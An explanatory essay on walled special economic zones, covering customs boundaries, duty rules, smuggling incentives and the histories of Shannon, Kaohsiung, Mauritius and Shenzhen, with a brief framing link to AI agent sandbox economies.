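# Special economic zones that were walled off and later opened, and what they suggest about AI agent sandboxes

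## What a walled zone is and what it means to open one

A special economic zone is a bounded area, or a legal status given to firms, where tax, customs, ownership or labour rules differ from the rest of the country. Governments mostly use zones to attract foreign factories, and a few have used them to try out policies they were not ready to apply everywhere. In *Addressing challenges related to Customs controls in free zones*, Polner and Kagawa (2018) trace the idea of such zones to the Roman free port on the island of Delos in 167 BC, and date the modern form to Shannon, Ireland, in 1959. In *Special Economic Zones*, a chapter of its 2019 investment report, UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, counted 5,383 zones in 147 economies, 2,543 of them in China.

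Many special economic zones sit behind a customs boundary. When a government sets freer rules inside that boundary and the zone does well, does the government later choose to open the boundary, and on what evidence? The answer matters to people who design sandbox economies (linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another, more or less apart from the human economy), because keeping such a market separate depends on what its owners decide once it succeeds.

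### The customs territory and its two lines

In *Special economic zones*, Bost found 82 terms for zones in use in 2019, most of them used in only one country. The most important term for the early cases is "export processing zone", which is a zone whose firms import materials duty-free on condition that they export what they make. Bost puts the usual export requirement at 80% to 100% of production. Some countries grant the same privileges to individual firms wherever they are located. Mexico had 6,181 such factories, known as maquiladoras, in 2018.

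Customs law, more than any fence, defines the boundary of a walled zone. The World Customs Organization (WCO)'s *Chapter 2 Definitions* (2008) defines a customs territory as the territory in which a state's customs law applies. These definitions belong to the Revised Kyoto Convention, a treaty on customs procedure. The treaty's chapter on free zones, in the WCO's *Specific Annex D* (2008), treats goods inside a zone as outside that territory, but only "insofar as import duties and taxes are concerned".

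Under this definition, a crate of motors in a free zone counts as outside the country for tariffs but inside it for every other purpose. Customs officers can still open the crate and seize it if the contents are illegal. Polner and Kagawa, who both worked at the WCO, complain that some countries read the definition more broadly and place the whole zone outside the customs territory, which keeps inspectors out too. Very few of the treaty's 115 parties had signed up to the free-zone chapter by 2018, so practice varies widely.

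Chinese officials call the boundary between a zone and foreign countries the "first line" and the boundary between the zone and the rest of China the "second line". The National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on the Hainan Free Trade Port* (2021) sets the rules for both lines in Hainan, an island province in the far south. Goods pass freely between the island and foreign countries unless they appear on a list of banned or restricted items. Goods leaving the island for the mainland go, in principle, through import formalities as though they came from abroad, while goods going from the mainland to the island count as ordinary domestic shipments. The second line therefore mainly stops untaxed goods from entering the mainland.

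Shenzhen, the Chinese city next to Hong Kong, had a physical fence along its second line. Other zones can enforce the line largely through bookkeeping, with officers comparing a firm's records of what came in and what went out, and making spot checks.

### Where duty falls due

Suppose a factory in an export processing zone imports a motor for 100, adds 150 of local labour and parts, and makes a water pump worth 250. The country charges a 10% tariff on both motors and pumps. The rest of this example applies real rules to these invented figures.

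The ship docks and the motor crosses the first line. No duty is due, and under the Kyoto rules the motor can normally stay in the zone for as long as its owner likes. The factory builds it into a pump. If the pump goes abroad, it crosses the first line again, and the government collects nothing. A factory outside the zone would have paid 10 on the motor at the port and had to claim the money back on export, if the country offered refunds at all.

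Duty is due when the pump crosses the second line to a buyer inside the country. The amount depends on what the government chooses to tax. The Government of India's *Special Economic Zone Act* calls the whole country outside the zones the Domestic Tariff Area. Under the Government of India's *Section 30 in The Special Economic Zones Act, 2005* (2005), goods that leave a zone for that area owe the same customs duties as imports. India therefore taxes the pump's full value, including the part that Indian workers added.

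| Where the factory is and where the pump goes | What the duty applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the zone, sold at home | The motor, at the port | 10 |
| In the zone, sold abroad | Nothing | 0 |
| In the zone, sold at home, standard Indian rule | The whole pump | 25 |
| In the zone, sold at home, duty on inputs only | The motor | 10 |
| In the zone, sold at home, Hainan's exemption | Nothing, if enough value is local | 0 |

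The usual reason for taxing the whole pump, according to Bost, is to avoid distorting competition in the home market. But the rule treats the zone factory like a foreign one and puts it at a disadvantage to an ordinary domestic factory, which paid 10 where the zone factory pays 25. The Financial Express's *SEZ units disappoined with minimal concessions* reports that this treatment has priced Indian zone goods out of the home market and left factories with idle capacity. India's commerce department has long asked for duty on the raw materials alone, according to Nandi, in *Govt allows temporary customs duty relief for SEZ units sold domestically*. Raj (2026), in *SEZ Units Domestic Sales*, reported that a similar proposal was under consideration in August 2026. It would put the zone factory and the ordinary factory on equal terms.

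Hainan's rule instead favors firms inside the zone. The law exempts goods made by firms in "encouraged industries" from duty once processing on the island has raised their value by a set percentage. Xinhua's *China turns Hainan Island into special customs supervision zone in opening-up drive* (2025) gives the threshold as 30%. A pump maker there who qualifies has an advantage over a mainland rival who paid duty on the motor. The choice of tax base at the second line therefore determines which factories the zone competes with and on what terms.

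### Why governments wall off freer rules

If a government thinks freer rules are good for business, why keep them behind a line?

The simplest reason to wall off a zone is to protect the country's tariffs, which bring in revenue and shelter domestic producers. If goods could enter one port duty-free and then travel freely to the rest of the country, importers everywhere would have a strong reason to use that port, which would undermine both purposes. A second line, between the zone and the rest of the country, lets a government give exporters cheap materials without giving them to everyone. Domestic firms that compete with imports then have less reason to oppose the zone.

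Political risk is another reason. UNCTAD notes that where nationwide reform is difficult, governments often see a zone as the only feasible option, or as a first step. Chen's *Change and continuity in special economic zones* describes China's first zones as containers for market practices, placed far from the political centre. Inside them the authorities could try investment laws and contractual employment, which the planned economy ruled out. A failure there would embarrass fewer people than a national one, and opponents of the reform could go on living under the old rules.

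A walled zone also lets a government learn from a small trial, which does less harm if it fails and leaves the rest of the country as a rough comparison. UNCTAD says that the largest zones, the province-sized ones that China pioneered, were originally meant to pilot reforms. The comparison is rougher than it looks because UNCTAD's definition of a zone includes infrastructure support as well as special rules, so a zone may boom as much because of its roads and power lines as because of its freedoms.

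Learning is the most appealing of these motives and probably the least common. The average zone covers about one square kilometre, and UNCTAD treats most zones as part of the package countries offer when they compete for mobile investment. Many are enclaves with few links to local suppliers. A government that set up a zone to win factories from its neighbours may never have meant to extend the zone's rules to anyone else. If so, a wall still standing after thirty years doesn't show that the rules failed.

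### Four ways to change the boundary

"Opening" a zone can mean several things, which differ in how much a government gives up and how easily it can take that back.

The most cautious way to open a walled zone is a controlled gate, which keeps the wall up but lets certain goods through on set terms. India introduced one in April 2026 for a year. Factories in its zones may sell some products domestically at reduced duty if they add at least 20% to the value of their inputs and were already in production by March 2025. Each factory's sales under the scheme may not exceed 30% of its highest annual exports in the previous three years. Nandi lists jewellery, petrol and diesel, farm products, vehicles and toys among the excluded goods. A finance ministry source told The Indian Express, in *Designed in backdrop of US tariffs, SEZ sops come into effect*, that the government was being selective "rather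 than opening the domestic market completely".

The duty relief is also small. ETV Bharat's *Govt Grants Limited Duty Benefits For Certain SEZs Units* (2026) reports that the duty falls from 7.5% to 6.5% on some goods, and to 20% on goods in the 30–40% bracket. An association of zone firms in Pune told the Financial Express that it had expected relief of eight percentage points and got about one. Few firms were using the scheme by September, and Dey (2026), in *Govt likely to extend SEZ duty relief beyond a year*, reported that the government would probably extend it. India introduced the scheme because export markets had weakened and factories stood idle. Nobody claimed that the zones' rules had worked well enough to earn them a wider market, and official data in the Indian Express suggest otherwise, since over 450 units in seven zones closed in five years.

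A government can also enlarge the zone, which extends its rules to more firms and people but brings no direct gain to those still outside the wall. Hainan is the extreme case. Since December 2025 the entire island, more than 30,000 square kilometres, has been one customs zone, with a second line between it and the mainland.

Copying is different again, because a city outside the zone adopts some of its rules, such as its company registration procedure or labour contracts, while the wall stays in place and goods from the zone are still charged duty at the second line. Chen credits Shenzhen's early reforms with prompting similar ones in other Chinese cities. In a GlobeNewswire press release, *Hainan Free Trade Port Releases Six New Institutional Integration Innovation Cases* (2026), Hainan's port office claims 188 institutional innovations, 43 of which have been adopted nationwide. Much of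 the latest batch is administrative, such as cutting a customs form for goods leaving the island from 105 items to 42. Changes like this are easy to copy because they don't threaten anyone's tariff protection.

Finally, the government can remove the wall by ceasing to police the second line altogether. This can happen for two opposite reasons. The national rules may have caught up with the zone's, so that the freer rules apply across the country and there is nothing left to police. This is roughly what Chen describes in South Korea and Taiwan, whose early export zones "effectively disappeared into the national economies". Or the zone may have lost its privileges, so that the country's old rules now apply inside it as well.

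Extension is a government's decision to apply a zone's rules to a larger area or to the whole country. Deliberate opening is when the authority that set up the boundary extends the zone's rules or removes the boundary. A controlled gate alone does not count as deliberate opening. India's gate will close on 31 March 2027 unless someone renews it.

### Leakage and the price gap

All four of these are decisions. Leakage happens without one, when goods, money or people cross the second line against the rules. It includes smuggling by boat, but also the pump factory that imports motors duty-free, builds no pumps, and sells the motors in town. The OECD, the group of mostly rich economies, finds that criminal networks exploit weak supervision in some free trade zones to divert illicit goods into the domestic market. The WCO's draft *Practical Guidance on Free Zones* (2020) says the organisation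 often hears of cargo going missing. It is hard to say how much leaks overall. According to Polner and Kagawa, the evidence on illicit trade through zones was anecdotal until systematic research began in 2018. A government that discovers leakage can respond by re-sealing, which means tightening the boundary or withdrawing privileges.

Most leakage of goods has a simple cause, the price gap: the difference between what a good costs inside the zone and what it sells for outside. Take a car that costs 10,000 duty-free in the zone, in a country with a 100% tariff on cars. Legal importers pay 10,000 for the car and 10,000 in duty, so it sells inland for 20,000. Moving a car across the line secretly costs 1,000. The smuggler has then spent 11,000 to earn 20,000, or to earn nothing if customs seizes the car. He breaks even when

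(1 − *p*) × 20,000 = 11,000,

where *p* is the chance of seizure, and that gives *p* = 45%. Customs would have to catch nearly every second car to make the trade unprofitable.

Suppose the government then cuts the national tariff to 20%. The car sells inland for 12,000, the smuggler still spends 11,000, and the break-even chance of seizure drops to about 8%. At a tariff of 10%, the inland price is 11,000 and smuggling earns nothing even if nobody guards the line. Fines also help, but less than the tariff cut. If a smuggler who is caught also pays 10,000, the break-even chance falls to 30% under the original tariff and about 5% under the 20% tariff.

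Extending the zone's low tariff to the rest of the country therefore shrinks the price gap that makes the wall necessary. But it also reduces what the wall was protecting, since tariff revenue on each legally imported car falls from 10,000 to 2,000 and domestic carmakers lose most of their shelter from foreign competition. The other changes to a boundary do much less to narrow the gap. Copying the zone's registration forms inland leaves the car's price there at 20,000 and the smuggler's margin unchanged. Enlarging the zone without changing the tariff outside it leaves the gap the same and puts more people on the side where cars are cheaper.

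A government may lower its tariffs because the zone persuaded it that freer trade works, or because it was tired of chasing smugglers. The tariff schedule afterwards looks the same either way, which makes the historical record harder to interpret.

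## Shannon, Kaohsiung and Mauritius: export processing zones and the national rules that followed

Dates can settle part of that question, since a government cannot have copied a rule from a zone if it already applied that rule to the whole country. By this test, governments learned less from the first modern export processing zones than the zones' reputation suggests. Exporters in the rest of Ireland had Shannon's main tax break before the zone existed, and Taiwan made its most important trade reforms before it opened the Kaohsiung zone in 1966. Mauritius, which passed its zone law in 1970, differs because a firm there could join the zone without moving.

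### An airport that jets could fly past

Shannon airport, on Ireland's west coast, depended on aircraft that had to refuel to cross the Atlantic. Up to 85% of transatlantic traffic stopped there in the 1940s, according to Shannon Chamber's *Shannon Free Zone at a Glance*. In January 1947 the minister proposing to make it the world's first customs-free airport told Ireland's parliament that customs checks could take up a large part of a journey by air, but only a trivial part of a journey by sea (Oireachtas, 1947). Transit passengers and cargo would therefore skip them. The customs line ran through the airport itself. Staff would keep sightseers and arriving passengers in a customs area with a lounge and a restaurant, parliament heard that February, so that nobody could collect untaxed goods from travellers in transit (Oireachtas, 1947).

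Jets threatened Shannon's business because they could fly further without refuelling. In the Senate debate on the *Customs-free Airport (Amendment) Bill, 1958* (Oireachtas, 1958), the minister called it "almost certain" that transit traffic would shrink. Shannon was by far the largest employer in the west of Ireland, and the government wanted factories and freight to replace the refuelling stops. Two Acts became law on 25 November 1958, and a development company started work the following January.

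The first of these laws, Ireland's *Finance (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act, 1958*, let the finance minister certify a company's operations at Shannon airport as exempt from income tax and corporation profits tax for 25 years. A company could qualify by making goods there for export, repackaging imported goods for export, repairing aircraft, or providing services that used air transport. Profits on anything sold into the rest of Ireland did not qualify.

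The second Act, the *Customs-Free Airport (Amendment) Act, 1958* (Irish Statute Book, 1958), introduced licences. Before granting one, the minister had to consider how far Irish firms elsewhere already did the same kind of business and how much the applicant would use air transport. He told the Senate that he wanted discretion in order to protect existing firms, so the boundary at Shannon limited competition as well as the movement of untaxed goods.

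Ireland charged duty only on the materials in Shannon goods sold inland, which put a Shannon factory on equal terms with one elsewhere in the country. The exception was goods containing materials subject to Irish import quotas. Ireland charged duty on these as finished products, because zone factories could buy the materials freely and their inland rivals could not.

Customs officers enforced the zone's boundary mostly through paperwork. A factory that sold anything inland had to record where each material came from, how much went into each unit, and who bought the product. If dutiable goods went missing and the firm couldn't explain why, it owed the duty on them. Anyone who knowingly received diverted goods could forfeit three times the goods' value. I found no figures for how much was diverted, only a minister's concern about high-duty goods, expressed in the debate.

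Before the scheme had begun, a senator in the same debate proposed extending it to Cork harbour, calling a free port there the "next logical step". The minister replied that he had found no evidence of commercial demand for one and would look for such demand before doing anything.

### From export relief to a single Irish rate

Ireland had been cutting tax on export profits nationally since 1956. The *Finance (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act, 1956* (Irish Statute Book, 1956) at first halved the tax, and the *Finance Act, 1957* (Irish Statute Book, 1957) then reduced both income tax and corporation profits tax on those profits to nil for later years. The rules on foreign ownership were loosening too. In February 1958, a speaker in the Oireachtas argued that a foreign exporter would avoid Ireland if a rival country let it start without a licence (Oireachtas, 1958).

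| Term | Rest of Ireland | Shannon zone |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on export profits | Halved under a 1956 law, then cut to nil under a 1957 law | Nil for 25 years from November 1958, and on some services as well |
| Foreign-owned factories | Restricted by laws of the 1930s, which a 1958 law relaxed for exporters | Free of those restrictions if they held an airport licence |
| Imported materials | Duty at the port | No duty unless the product entered the rest of Ireland |

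Shannon's tax exemption was therefore a longer and broader version of a concession that exporters already had elsewhere. The 1958 Act excluded certified zone profits from the national scheme so that no firm could claim both. Shannon was new in combining tax relief with duty-free materials, ready premises and an airport.

The European Commission influenced the later changes to Irish tax more than Shannon did. Ireland joined the European Economic Community in 1973, and the Commission, which polices state aid, objected to tax relief that depended on exporting. In a common market, such relief amounts to a subsidy for selling to the other members. Ireland closed the national scheme to new claimants and let existing ones keep their relief until 1990. From January 1981 it taxed all manufacturing profits at 10%, wherever the goods were sold, compared with a standard rate of 45%.

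That removed the export condition but kept the distinction between manufacturing and other activities. Shannon retained a small privilege, because a minister could certify non-manufacturing operations at the airport to receive the manufacturers' relief. The provision allowing this dated from the early 1980s and was carried into the Irish Statute Book's *Taxes Consolidation Act, 1997* (1997).

In the late 1990s the Commission objected to the 10% rate as well, because it favoured one sector over others. Ireland agreed to phase it out and lowered its standard rate in yearly steps from 32% in 1998 to 12.5% on all trading income in 2003. Manufacturers already on the 10% rate could keep it until the end of 2010.

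Outside pressure led Ireland to merge its tax rates, but Ireland could have satisfied the Commission by taxing manufacturers at 32% like everyone else. It chose a low rate instead because it was competing for foreign factories that could leave, and because two decades of low taxes had persuaded its politicians that the policy worked. The evidence for this came from exporters across the country, and the zone's record was a small part of it.

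The zone lost its separate institutions gradually. According to the Irish Statute Book, a 2004 Act repealed the licensing sections, and legalblog.ie's *Industrial Policy* reports that national agencies took over the development company's work with businesses in 2014. Shannon may have had more influence abroad than at home. According to Declassified UK, its reputation reached Beijing, which went on to build its own first zones.

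### Kaohsiung's wall

Taiwan's zone began as a compromise with the United States. According to *Zoning as a Space of Compromise and Experimentation* (Hsu and Park, 2016), American aid of about $100 million a year helped to finance the island from 1951 to 1965. In December 1959 American officials made further aid conditional on reforms, including a single exchange rate and the sale of state companies. Taiwan's government accepted some of these and refused others, including the sale. Its 1960 list of 19 proposed reforms included an export processing zone.

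Taiwanese officials had considered a free port like Hong Kong, where money and people would move freely as well as goods. They dropped the idea because Taiwan was still formally at war with China and they feared that this openness would cause unrest. An export processing zone let them admit foreign factories while keeping their controls over the rest of the economy.

Legislators still objected that two firms making the same product would be treated differently if only one was in the zone, and the zone reminded some people of the foreign concessions in old China. At a briefing in August 1965, members of the provincial assembly complained that privileged factories would hurt local ones. Smuggling was a particular worry, because the zone was beside a city and thousands of workers would walk in and out every day. The government banned people from living in the zone and surrounded it with a high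 wall, watchtowers and police posts.

UNIDO's *New Role of Industrial Free Zones*, a paper from the UN's industrial development body, describes what firms got in return. They paid no import duty on machinery or materials, and customs officers finished their inspections within 24 hours. The tax office, the bank and the power company all had branches inside the zone, so firms didn't have to travel to Taipei. Firms had to export everything they made and send leftover foreign materials back abroad.

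Kaohsiung opened on 3 December 1966 with targets for 1970 of 120 factories, 15,000 workers and $72 million of annual exports. By early 1968, officials quoted by Taiwan Today claimed it had passed them all. But Crook (2011), in *taiwans export processing zones*, gives only 5,625 workers for late 1967, so the officials were probably counting approved projects. The boom came a little later, and in 1969 the government chose sites for two more zones, at Nanzi and Taichung, because Kaohsiung was nearly full.

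| Year | Workers in the zones | Exports |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3,000 | – |
| Late 1967 | 5,625 | – |
| 1971–72 | 53,906 in Kaohsiung alone (January 1972) | $156 million licensed from Kaohsiung (1971) |
| 1974 | – | About $0.5 billion, or 9% of Taiwan's total |
| 1976 | Just under 75,000 | – |
| 1984 | – | 6.5% of Taiwan's total |
| 2000 | – | $8.7 billion |

About four-fifths of the workers in 1976 were women. According to UNIDO's paper, they were learning little. Factories flew in parts, had them wired or welded, and flew them out again, so a worker could become very good at one step without learning how to build a radio.

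### How the line at Kaohsiung loosened

The wall kept out local suppliers as well as smugglers. Taiwan Business TOPICS's *Taiwan's Export Processing Zones* (2016) reports that only 2.1% of the inputs shipped into the zone in 1967 came from Taiwan. The share rose to 17% in 1973 and 33% in the 1980s.

Part of the rise came from a change in the rules. Zone factories asked the government to let them contract work out to firms beyond the wall, which was cheaper and more flexible than hiring. Hsu and Park date the first relaxation to 1974, when a factory could send out up to 30% of its production process. The government relaxed the rules again in 1979 and removed the limit in 1988. This modest, deliberate opening gave factories outside the wall a chance to learn foreign methods.

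Sales to Taiwanese customers were also allowed gradually, as long as the seller paid the duty. *Export Processing Zones in Taiwan* (Tsai, 2018) links this to a change in who invested. Foreign firms now wanted local partners who understood the Taiwanese market, and joint ventures rose from 17% of investment in the zones in 1981 to 40% in 1986.

The zones kept operating after the difference between their rules and the national ones ended. Taiwan Today's *EPZ continues robust output growth in Taiwan* (2014) reported 81,274 workers there, more than in 1976, so Chen's remark that the zones "effectively disappeared" into the national economy describes their privileges better than their factories. The authorities changed "export" to "economic" in the zones' English name in 1999, and Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's export processing zones aiming for 5% production value growth* (2021) reported plans to rename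 them again.

### Did the zone liberalise Taiwan?

Taiwan's exports quadrupled before the Kaohsiung zone opened, from $119 million in 1953 to $487 million in 1965, according to Taiwan Review. That growth came too early for the zone to have started Taiwan's economic miracle, as popular accounts claim it did. Tsai follows the economist Maurice Scott in giving most of the credit to reforms of the late 1950s, when the government unified and devalued the exchange rate and began refunding import duties to exporters.

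Her best evidence is where firms chose to locate. Textiles led the early export boom but were almost absent from the zones. Electronics dominated the zones, but the zones produced only a tenth of Taiwan's electronics in 1970 and a quarter at their peak in 1982. Most of the big foreign manufacturers built near Taipei instead. In 1981 a fifth of the Nanzi zone was still empty. Firms outside the zones could get the same import duty relief through refunds, or by registering as a "bonded factory", where customs officers supervised duty-free materials on site.

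Hsu and Park say firms chose the zone for convenience. Elsewhere, a foreign exporter had to put down a deposit and wait until the goods had shipped to get it back, and getting a factory approved and running took about a year. The zone spared exporters most of that. This would have mattered most to firms new to Taiwan, and it is a contribution that export shares don't measure.

The political scientist Robert Wade gives the zones a larger role in Taiwan's growth than Tsai does, partly because he counts bonded factories as miniature zones. He has a point if we accept that definition, but it also implies that the wall was unnecessary. I think Tsai is closer to the truth in concluding that Taiwan would have grown much the same without the zones, although her figures cannot rule out that officials learned something from running them.

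K. T. Li, an official who helped plan Kaohsiung, said that all of Taiwan should become one export processing zone. Hsu and Park add that a government can also use a zone to placate its critics while refusing wider reform. American pressure helped create the zone boundary in Taiwan, and European pressure helped remove one in Ireland.

### Mauritius: a zone without a fence

Taiwan's bonded factories had shown that customs officers could supervise a single building as well as a walled estate. Mauritius, a sugar-growing island in the Indian Ocean, applied that idea to its whole zone. Under its Export Processing Zones Act of 1970, a firm anywhere on the island could apply for a certificate that let it import materials duty-free and gave it a tax holiday in exchange for exporting. The second line ran around each certified factory and consisted of stock records, bonds and inspections.

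This let factories go to the villages where the workers lived, which avoided the labour shortage that Kaohsiung's employers complained of. It also let the zone grow from a few hundred workers in 1971 to nearly 90,000 by the late 1980s, mostly in clothing. In the mid-1980s the zone's exports overtook sugar. Tsai cites an International Labour Organization survey in which zones provided an average of 2% of manufacturing jobs across 48 developing countries in the mid-1980s, compared with 78% in Mauritius. She observes that at that level one could call the entire country a zone.

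Mauritius was still legally two economies. The economist Dani Rodrik, in a 1999 book on openness and developing countries, used it to show how a government can open up without first defeating the opponents of trade. Factories that made goods for the home market kept their tariffs, which protected the jobs of the men who worked in them. The zone hired mainly women, many of whom had not worked for wages before. Its growth therefore did not push up wages in the protected factories, and their owners had little reason to oppose the zone.

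Rodrik's account explains why the zone could start and also implies that its boundary would be hard to remove. The arrangement worked because it left protected firms alone, and extending the zone's free trade to the whole island would have exposed them to foreign competition. Mauritius kept high tariffs through the 1980s, when the zone was most successful.

### The rule against export subsidies

By the 1990s, zones everywhere faced a new outside pressure. The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, prohibits its members from giving subsidies that depend on exporting, and tax that a government chooses not to collect can count as a subsidy.

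The WTO rule allows most of an export processing zone's customs privileges but not its tax holiday. A government may waive the duty on a motor that goes into an exported pump, provided it waives no more than was due. It may not waive the tax on the profit from that pump on condition that the pump is exported. Nor may it waive the duty on the factory's machine tools on that condition, because the tools stay behind.

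The poorest countries are exempt. Other developing countries had until the end of 2002 to comply, and the WTO gave some of them, including Mauritius, more time.

A government whose tax break falls under the rule has three options. It can withdraw the break and risk losing its exporters. It can drop the export condition and let zone firms sell at home while still paying less tax. That is legal in principle, but firms outside the zone then face low-tax rivals in their own market, and they will either demand the same rate or apply to join. Or it can tax all firms at one rate. The WTO does not require a single rate or set its level, but the rule makes a separate regime much harder to defend.

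The cost of extending a zone's low tax rate to every firm depends on how big the zone is. Suppose ordinary firms pay 30%, zone firms pay 10%, and all firms together earn profits of 100. If the zone earns 20 of that, the government collects 26. Extending the 10% rate to everyone leaves it with 10, a loss of more than 60%. If the zone earns 78, the government collects only 14.4 before the extension and loses about 30% of it afterward. These figures are invented and ignore any new investment, but they show why extending the low rate costs less when the zone is already successful, because the government has already given up most of the revenue it would lose.

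Mauritius merged its two regimes by abolishing the zone as a separate legal category in 2006 and announcing a single company tax of 15% from the following year. Zone firms were already paying 15%, while ordinary companies were paying 25%. The government was also lowering tariffs, so national taxes and tariffs were both moving towards the zone's terms.

The zone's success is a poor explanation for the timing of the merger. The zone had lost about a quarter of its jobs since 2000, and in 2005 rich countries had ended the clothing quotas that had led many manufacturers to Mauritius. The European Union was also cutting the price it paid for the island's sugar. The WTO deadline made the export condition a liability, but Mauritius could have waited longer. Like Ireland, it merged its two regimes at the lower tax rate, which suggests it was competing for investment. The zone's earlier success probably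 helped by making 15% look affordable and by shrinking the group that Rodrik's bargain had protected. Tunisia, which also gave its exporters a special status wherever they were located, kept its two regimes apart for much longer.

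## Shenzhen, 1979 to 1986: building the wall and policing it

China fenced off a whole district at Shenzhen, its best-known walled zone, whereas Mauritius ran its second line through the stockrooms of individual factories. The district covered 327.5 square kilometres of farms, villages and building sites beside Hong Kong. Foreign firms could use the zone from 1980, but for its first four years it had no wall facing the rest of China, and in 1982 smuggling gave its opponents a strong argument against it. Guards began checking traffic on the inland side in August 1984, as a trial, and the full system started in April 1986.

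### Next to Hong Kong and far from everything else

Wu Nansheng, the Guangdong official who later ran the province's zones, wanted to start the zones in Shantou, an old trading port with plenty of workers. Shenzhen had land but few workers and very little infrastructure. According to the CUHK Bulletin (1985), a periodical of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, the leadership chose several different sites at once to test a variety of models.

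The Bulletin also suggests that a remote site appealed to officials because they saw the zones as a "foreign" system and did not want one near a large population. At the edge of the country they could control who came and went, and any harm to neighbouring areas would be small. Hong Kong made up for the remoteness because it could supply capital, managers and a busy port.

Bao'an County, which became Shenzhen, was best known as a gateway for illegal migration to Hong Kong, according to Zhou's *From the Third Front to the Second Line*. So many young men had left that the soldiers who came to build the city nicknamed the remaining residents "Division 386199", after the dates of China's holidays for women, children and the elderly.

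### What the zone offered

The National People's Congress' *Regulations on Special Economic Zones in Guangdong Province* (1980) set a 15% income tax for firms in the zone, lower than in the rest of China. Firms that invested more than $5 million or brought in advanced technology could get a further cut of 20–50% or pay no tax for one to three years, according to *Relations between Hong Kong and China* (1986), a British Foreign and Commonwealth Office file.

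Zone firms imported machinery and materials duty-free. They could send after-tax profits abroad and take their money out if they closed early. The state kept ownership of the land and let investors use it for a fee, on terms that varied with the type of business.

The labour rules were a sharper break with Chinese practice. Elsewhere, workers had the "iron rice bowl", a job that was almost impossible to lose. In the zone, firms tested applicants, hired them on contracts that set out their wages, and could dismiss them under those contracts. Workers could also resign.

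In return, firms were supposed to sell abroad. They could sell inside China only if the provincial zone committee approved and the goods cleared customs. But much of what Shenzhen made stayed in the country, and direct exports were only a third of its sales in 1984.

Local officials went further than the regulations allowed. *Learning from Shenzhen* (O'Donnell, Wong and Bach, 2017) describes Luo Jinxing, a housing official who estimated that he needed a billion yuan to develop four square kilometres. Beijing had budgeted 30 million for infrastructure. On 1 January 1980, nearly eight months before the regulations, Luo signed an agreement with a Hong Kong investor to build the first commercial housing estate in the People's Republic, with 85% of the profits going to the city. Shenzhen's government did not give such deals legal protection until November 1982.

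### Leakage before the fence

Some early smuggling was small and personal. O'Donnell and colleagues report that Shenzhen residents used cross-border work permits to take forbidden jobs in Hong Kong and came home with consumer goods that mainland shops didn't yet sell. The price gap therefore came from shortage as well as tariffs. Once the goods were in Shenzhen, no continuous barrier stopped them from travelling inland.

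Outsiders got into the zone too. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *China's economic relationship with Hong Kong* (1982) includes a November 1981 report on an interview that Cao Xizhe, a Shenzhen municipal secretary, gave to a Hong Kong newspaper. Cao said that outsiders were already living in the zone illegally and that fines had not deterred them. Money also crossed, and by 1986 an estimated HK$3–4 billion in Hong Kong banknotes was circulating in China, especially in Guangdong.

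Guangdong officials knew that smuggling into China was a problem. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Local Intelligence Committee assessment* (1982) records that the head of the province's customs service led a delegation to Hong Kong to discuss how to control it. There is no good measure of how much was smuggled through Shenzhen in these years, because there were no customs posts along the zone's inland side to count it.

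### The campaign of 1982

Chen Yun was one of the party's most senior leaders and headed its Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which investigates party members. In a December 1981 speech, he said that China should not add to its four zones, and warned of side effects such as foreign banknotes undermining the yuan.

Early in 1982 the leadership held conferences on Guangdong and Fujian, the two provinces with zones. Both had enjoyed "special policies and flexible measures" since 1979, which gave them more power over foreign trade, according to *China's Special Economic Zones and Open Coastal Cities*. *From Public Critique to Secret Assistance*, a study of the episode, says that Chen Yun's commission attacked Guangdong's reforms at the conferences, "using anti-smuggling as an excuse". Beijing then curbed the two provinces' special policies and began a campaign to restore orthodox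 ideology in the party there.

Smuggling was a real problem, though it may also have been a convenient argument, and officials were involved in it. In January 1983 the authorities executed Wang Zhong, a former party secretary of Haifeng, a county on the Guangdong coast, for embezzling seized smuggled goods and taking bribes.

The critics had a good case. In a planned economy the state decided what to import and at what price to sell it, so smuggled televisions disrupted the plan as well as costing the state revenue. Shenzhen's officials were signing contracts that no law allowed, so it was reasonable to wonder whether they would obey customs law. Most of the zone's inland boundary still had no physical barrier, so nobody could assure Beijing that duty-free goods would stay inside.

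The critics also had an ideological objection that better customs work could not answer. According to O'Donnell and colleagues, Chen Yun and Bo Yibo, another party elder, worried that the changes in Shenzhen could turn China from socialist to capitalist and weaken the party's claim to rule. Wang's history of the debates over the zones, *中國經濟特區成敗*, says party members also argued over whether the zones had any basis in Marxist theory and whether they might become new foreign concessions, the enclaves that foreign powers had once run in Chinese ports. Taiwan's legislators had heard the same comparison in the 1960s.

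Ren Zhongyi, Guangdong's reformist party secretary, conceded that smuggling and bribery were serious problems and wanted to fight them more effectively, but he also wanted the province to open further. Liang Xiang, Shenzhen's party secretary and mayor, argued for the zone with what he called "ant theory". Ants come to a place only after a scout has found something sweet there, and he thought liberal rules would draw foreign capital in the same way.

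Geography supported the reformers' case. Wang Zhong had taken his bribes in Haifeng, which was outside the zones. Hong Kong goods were worth more on the mainland wherever a boat could land them, so closing Shenzhen would have left most of the incentive for smuggling intact.

Neither side could point to results, though. The November 1981 report put foreign investment in Shenzhen at about HK$1.1 billion and, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office file, concluded that there had been no major breakthrough. Political support mattered more than results. *From Public Critique to Secret Assistance* finds that some members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making body, quietly backed Guangdong while the public attack continued, and that private approval gradually replaced the public hard line.

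### Building the second line

The idea of a fence predated this quarrel. The Shenzhen Municipal Government's *Construction of the Shenzhen Special Economic Zone control line* (2022), which draws on the city's archives, traces it to a 1981 conference on the zones in Guangdong and Fujian. Under the reform programme that followed in August, officials would first mark the boundary more clearly, starting with Shenzhen's northern edge, and then let nearly all imports into the zone duty-free, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office.

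Cao put the cost of a wire fence and a customs post at around 200 million yuan. British officials thought this was so expensive that China was unlikely to fence off the whole zone soon. But Shenzhen set up a construction headquarters in February 1982, and in June the State Council, China's cabinet, approved a plan to fortify the whole line without relying on natural barriers.

Work began that month on six road checkpoints, two coastal police posts, a patrol road, a wire fence, lighting and telephone lines. Yicai Global's *China to Destroy Shenzhen Special Economic Zone Wall to Foster Local Development* gives the fence's height as 2.8 metres. Army engineers helped build it, and Zhou describes former soldiers carrying railings of 700–800 kilograms uphill by hand. Gu, Hu and Li (2026) report in *The Spatial Effects of Labor Mobility Restrictions* that the builders followed the mountains instead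 of the administrative boundary in places, to save money and effort.

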